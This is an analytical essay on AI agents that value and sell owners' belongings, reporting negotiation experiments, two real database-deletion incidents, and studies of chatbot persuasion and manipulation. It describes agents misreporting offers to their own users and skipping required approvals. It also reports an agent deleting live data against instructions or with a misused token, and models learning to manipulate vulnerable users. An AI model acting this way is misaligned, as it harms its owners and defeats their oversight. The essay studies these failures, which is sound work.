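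A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu made its messages include one sentence revealing the principal's limit, the gain fell to zero, because the other side offered exactly that amount and would not go higher. Liu had programmed the other side to exploit such a disclosure, which many AI negotiators fail to do. But the models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, so an owner can't assume that an agent will keep it private.

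Across all models, the agent breached at least one of its duties in 48% of agreements, for example by going below the principal's limit, revealing confidential information or skipping a required approval. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, agents agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval. Some principals raised their limit partway through, as Ana might if her plans changed, and an agent that used the old figure failed the task.

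### Whether consulting the owner helps

The agents in Project Deal couldn't consult their owners, and Anthropic said it wouldn't recommend this outside an experiment. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what consultation adds. In some negotiations, the agent began with a full written description of what its user wanted. In others, it had to ask a simulated user, played by another language model. Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. A conversation at the start accounted for about half of this gain (7.0%), while a user who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" added nothing.

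However, in 14.3% of the games, agents misled or pressured their own users. They misreported offers, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented deadlines. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. An owner with a floor of $50 would have approved the sale and lost $2 without making a mistake herself.

Agents can also achieve less when people stay involved. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. They could use an AI adviser, a coach that commented on their own proposals, or a delegate that acted for them. More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. When people kept control, they often changed or ignored proposals that would have made the group better off.

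The experimenters had set the value of every chip, so overriding a good proposal was a mistake. If Ana overrides a proposal about her belongings, that might be the first sign that she is attached to something. Keeping her out of the negotiation makes more sense once the agent knows the least she would accept than while it is still guessing.

### Two deleted databases

A bad sale usually costs the owner the difference between two prices. Deleting data can cause a far larger loss, and two public cases show how an agent can cause such a loss without misjudging what the data is worth.

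In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin found that he could restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

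The clearest failure was that the agent disobeyed Lemkin's instruction, which covered the deletion. Following it would have protected the data whatever value the agent placed on it. There is also little sign that the agent undervalued the database, since it later called the loss catastrophic. But its later messages are weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without having any record of why it acted.

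The other case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by using an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also erased the backups. Railway later recovered the data.

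Here the agent seems mainly to have misidentified the asset. It later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Test data is usually easy to replace, so a low valuation would have been reasonable if the guess had been right. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a token that it had not been given for this purpose. A more accurate estimate of the live data's worth would not have helped unless the agent had also checked which data it was deleting.

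However highly Ana's agent valued her photographs, it would make the same mistake if it took their folder for a set of duplicates.

### How often people say yes

People approve most of what agents ask, which weakens the obvious safeguard of requiring the owner's approval before anything irreversible. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests.

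A 93% approval rate doesn't establish that people approve without looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and its user refuses 70. A careful user might refuse all ten harmful requests and 60 others, while a user who refused 70 at random would probably stop at most one of the harmful ones. Both would have the same approval rate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and measure how often users refuse them.

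The difference matters a lot for Ana's folder, where the agent estimated a 2% chance of losing photographs worth $5,000. If she approved 93% of deletions regardless of what they contained, asking her would have an expected value of about −$84, only slightly better than the −$90 from deleting the folder without asking. The agent would also have a record of her consent, which might make any loss look like her decision.

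Many people stop approving each action as they get used to an agent. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. That is sensible when mistakes can be corrected, but it offers little protection when one command deletes a database in seconds.

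Asking is therefore a better safeguard when the agent does it rarely. Ana's agent could freely move files to a folder she can restore them from, and ask her only before deleting files permanently.

### How exact a valuation each action needs

How accurately an agent must know a valuation depends largely on whether it can undo the action and whether the asset has a market price. The table gives examples of each combination.

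| | Has a market price | Has no market price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to undo | Advertising a bicycle or buying something returnable: a rough estimate | Moving personal files to a recoverable folder: almost none |
| Hard to undo | Selling a bicycle or a flat: whether the offer is above the floor | Deleting the only copy of photographs: a lower bound on the loss |

When an action is easy to undo, the harm from a mistake is limited to roughly the trouble of reversing it. If Ana's agent advertises her bicycle for $350, she can withdraw the advertisement. The duplicate snowboard was this kind of mistake if its new owner could return or resell it.

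Selling the bicycle is hard to undo, but the agent usually needs only a rough idea of Ana's floor. With that, it would reject $200, and a mistake about an offer close to her floor, such as $390, costs her little. The market price also limits her loss if she would be happy with a replacement.

The flat needs more precision, because an error in the rate of exchange between price and delay can cost Ana thousands.

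Finding a second copy of the photographs would change what the agent should do, but a more exact valuation would not. The agent should therefore focus on identifying the files and checking the backups, and refuse to delete anything it can't identify.

Some actions can't be undone even though they delete nothing and cost nothing at the time. An agent that tells a buyer the lowest price Ana would accept, for example, can't take that back. An agent can also be wrong about whether it can undo something. Replit's agent reported that the data was gone when it was recoverable, while at PocketOS the backups were stored in the volume that the agent deleted. Before treating a deletion as reversible, an agent should confirm that a separate copy exists and that it opens.

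## Whether the agent changes the valuation it asks about

In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each owner, asked for a minimum price, and then bargained as though the owner had that price in mind beforehand. If people partly form their valuations while answering, the interview may have helped set the price. Ana's agent could change her minimum by mentioning a price or by choosing which facts about the bicycle to bring up, or because it serves someone who gains when she sells cheaply. Recent experiments show that AI assistants can change what people choose and how much they spend. Most of these experiments concern buying, so they are only indirect evidence about the price an owner would accept.

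### A price the agent mentions first

Some of the best evidence from real sales concerns an algorithm that doesn't hold conversations. The American property website Zillow uses it to publish an estimate of each home's market value (the "Zestimate"). *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) tested whether sellers follow these estimates. Better homes would have higher estimates and higher asking prices even if sellers ignored Zillow, so the researchers used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its formula and the estimates suddenly moved. For every 1% that the estimate rose, sellers in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh asked about 0.73% more. At that rate, if Zillow overestimated a $310,000 flat like Ana's by 5%, she would ask about $11,000 more.

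Zillow then uses the asking price to update its estimate. An agent could fall into a similar loop if it mentioned $300, heard Ana say $320, and took her answer as independent evidence that $300 was about right. Fu and colleagues found that errors in Zillow's estimates fade, because only part of each error carries over to the next step.

Hearing a price can also help an owner. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that Zillow's price estimates make sellers less uncertain, so they set higher reservation prices and wait for buyers who value the home more. On average, both buyers and sellers gain.

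An assistant can even weaken an anchor that came from somewhere else. In an experiment reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), British and American adults considered a random figure of either 100 or 50,000, then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. The higher figure raised the median answer by 24,000 among people without AI, but by only 2,000 among people who had to consult a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect, because 30% of the chatbot group dropped out, against 6% of the others. A chatbot can also help people find the correct answer, about 9,900, but it can't look up Ana's floor.

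The same chatbot made another bias worse. When a magazine's price list included a plainly inferior option that made the expensive subscription look good, the chatbot's advice pushed more people towards that subscription.

### The features it explains or leaves out

An agent has to choose what to tell Ana, and the COSHOP benchmark is based on the idea that shoppers sometimes need an explanation before they can form a preference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can exploit this. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality. Afterwards, they asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones.

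| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

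The best predictors of a successful conversation were caveats about the non-sponsored books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbots also praised sponsored books lavishly, but this didn't predict success. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the correlations may partly reflect which customers were easy to persuade. But they suggest that an agent could lower Ana's floor without criticizing her bicycle, by describing its good points briefly and the alternatives at length.

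A chatbot can also steer people without being told to. In *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and kept whatever was left. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. A version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards expensive items raised spending the most, by over €1 on average. The products' customer ratings were no better. Zac and Gal attribute the increase partly to wording and partly to the products people saw, since the chatbots favoured established brands while Amazon's search favours best sellers.

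### Whose interest it serves

Choosing a book or a shirt is partly a matter of taste, so it is hard to show that the chatbot led anyone to choose badly. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoids this problem with a choice between two funds that tracked the same index. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period and then chose a fund. One fund had a lower fee on each purchase, and the other had a lower fee at the end. For any given investment plan, one fund always paid more, however the index moved. A chatbot promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. In another version, the chatbot came from a "bank", played by another participant, who could earn a bonus from the investor's choice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

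| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank that could earn a bonus | 90% | 35% |
| Person earning a commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore prevent many mistakes or cause many more, depending on an instruction they didn't see.

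*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar effect on ratings. People who talked to an agent with a hidden incentive rated the option it favoured 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower, than people who talked to a neutral agent.

Checking an agent's language for pressure would not reliably reveal such influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model with 10,101 people in three countries. In conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often.

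### Whether people noticed and whether disclosure helped

Most people in these shopping experiments did not notice the steering. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade book buyers, only 22% reported any bias. Zac and Gal also found that shoppers didn't detect the steering. Those using AI trusted their source less than those using search did, but this mild distrust evidently didn't protect them from being steered.

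The warning and labels in the book experiment reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling investors that the bank could profit from their choice made no detectable difference. But Greubel and colleagues didn't tell them which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't know in which direction to correct the advice.

A fuller disclosure worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), where 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim,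 support rose by only 6.3 points.

People may need to know what an agent is trying to make them do, and how, before they can discount its advice. But these experiments differed in more than the disclosure. People can keep their old opinion about a policy, but they still need advice when choosing between unfamiliar funds. No experiment here tested how full disclosure affects the price an owner would accept.

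### An agent paid by Ana's satisfaction

An agent with no sponsor can still gain from changing its principal's valuation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that changes along with the person. The score at time *t* is *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>t</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>), where the agent's action *a*<sub>t</sub> takes the world from state *s*<sub>t</sub> to *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, and *θ*<sub>t</sub> covers everything that affects how the person judges the result, including beliefs and emotions. Because its actions can change *θ*, the agent can raise its score either by doing better or by changing the person's standards.

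Suppose Ana's floor is $400, her best offer is $340, and the agent's pay depends on how far the sale price exceeds her floor. The agent can find a buyer who will pay $430, or it can keep mentioning the worn gears until her floor drops to $280 and then accept the $340 offer.

| Plan | Gain by the $400 floor | Gain by the $280 floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the bicycle | $0 | $0 |
| Find the $430 buyer | $30 | $150 |
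| Talk her down and sell for $340 | −$60 | $60 |

If the agent finds the buyer, Ana's floor stays at $400 and she ends up $30 better off. If the agent talks her down, her floor drops to $280 and she ends up $60 better off, measured against that new floor. An agent that maximises her satisfaction after the sale will therefore talk her down, even if nobody intended it to manipulate her.

The agent's incentive to change a person's valuation can grow as it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the agent can make one irreversible change to a person. If the change lets the agent earn a higher average reward than it ever could otherwise, making the change is the best plan over a long enough period. Suppose that persuading Ana to care less about her belongings would lose the agent $100 worth of her goodwill now, but add $20 worth of satisfaction to each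 later sale. The agent would be $40 worse off after three sales but $100 better off after ten. Making the agent short-sighted would not solve the problem, because it would then ignore any regret Ana felt later.

The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose standards should count, and finds a flaw in each. If the agent always uses Ana's original floor, it gains nothing by persuading her to accept less, but it will keep refusing $350 even after she loses interest in cycling. A more cautious rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. With the two floors in the table, this rule allows the $430 sale and forbids the $340 one. But if a conversation could also raise Ana's floor to $450, the rule would forbid the $430 sale too, and the agent would have to leave the bicycle unsold.

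Later research found language models acting on this incentive. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who tested such an agent on a few careful owners could easily miss the problem.

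### What separates help from manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the person still accepts them after examining them. By this definition, the agent may tell Ana that bicycles like hers sell for $300, but may not invent a rival seller. An agent that mentions the worn gears but omits the new tyres is harder to judge, because everything it says is true.

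One response is to require the agent to be neutral. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including a strict version of this one, under which the agent must let Ana's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. The agent might then ask only, "What is the least you would take?"

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that no system that structures people's choices is neutral, and that asking about a preference helps to form it. Even careful designers can misjudge the effect of a question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording a question about two paths to encourage one way of judging them shifted answers towards a different one. The channel also affects what people choose. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found across eleven studies that shoppers chose expensive upgrades more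 often through voice assistants than through screens or text.

A strictly neutral agent could also serve Ana badly. If she thinks a replacement would cost $450 when it would actually cost $300, an agent that doesn't correct her avoids changing her floor but lets her turn down a good offer.

If every question influences her valuation, the procedure has to protect her from that influence, as the "building code" proposed by Payne and his colleagues is meant to do. The agent could, for instance, use balanced starting prices. But it needs some idea of her floor to choose a fair pair, because $200 and $600 are balanced around $400, while $100 and $500 are balanced around $300. Balanced starting prices also don't address the missing tyres.

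Disclosure would help Ana most if the agent told her in which direction its interests could bias it, for example, "I am paid only if you sell, so I gain if you accept less." Disclosure would not have helped the shoppers who spent more with ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, because nobody had told those chatbots to raise spending. An agent trained on satisfaction ratings might also have no sponsor to disclose.

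If Ana lowered her floor only because she was tired or flustered, asking again after a delay would reveal that. But she may repeat $280 next week because she remembers saying it, or because the persuasion has lasted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments in which effects on political attitudes lasted for weeks. Her answer may also change for a good reason, such as a new job within walking distance. And the $340 buyer may not wait.

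The remaining proposal is to explain the influence to her and see whether she still endorses the result. Salvi and colleagues came close to testing this. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. This is weak evidence that people endorsed the persuasion, because they could not switch to a different book.

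A person's sincere endorsement can itself result from the agent's influence. If the agent convinces Ana that her bicycle is hardly worth keeping, she may be grateful to it. Kanwal and Tran would judge the result partly by the person's final preferences, which the agent may have influenced in this way. They would also limit how far an agent may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. With a $50 limit, the agent could still trick Ana into lowering her floor by $50, but it could not tell her about a cracked frame that should lower it by $200.

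A written record would help Ana tell these cases apart. She could state a floor before the agent says anything, and the agent could save that figure alongside her later one and everything it said in between. She or a friend could then check whether a cracked frame or mere repetition had brought her figure down. They would still have to work out what the agent had left out.
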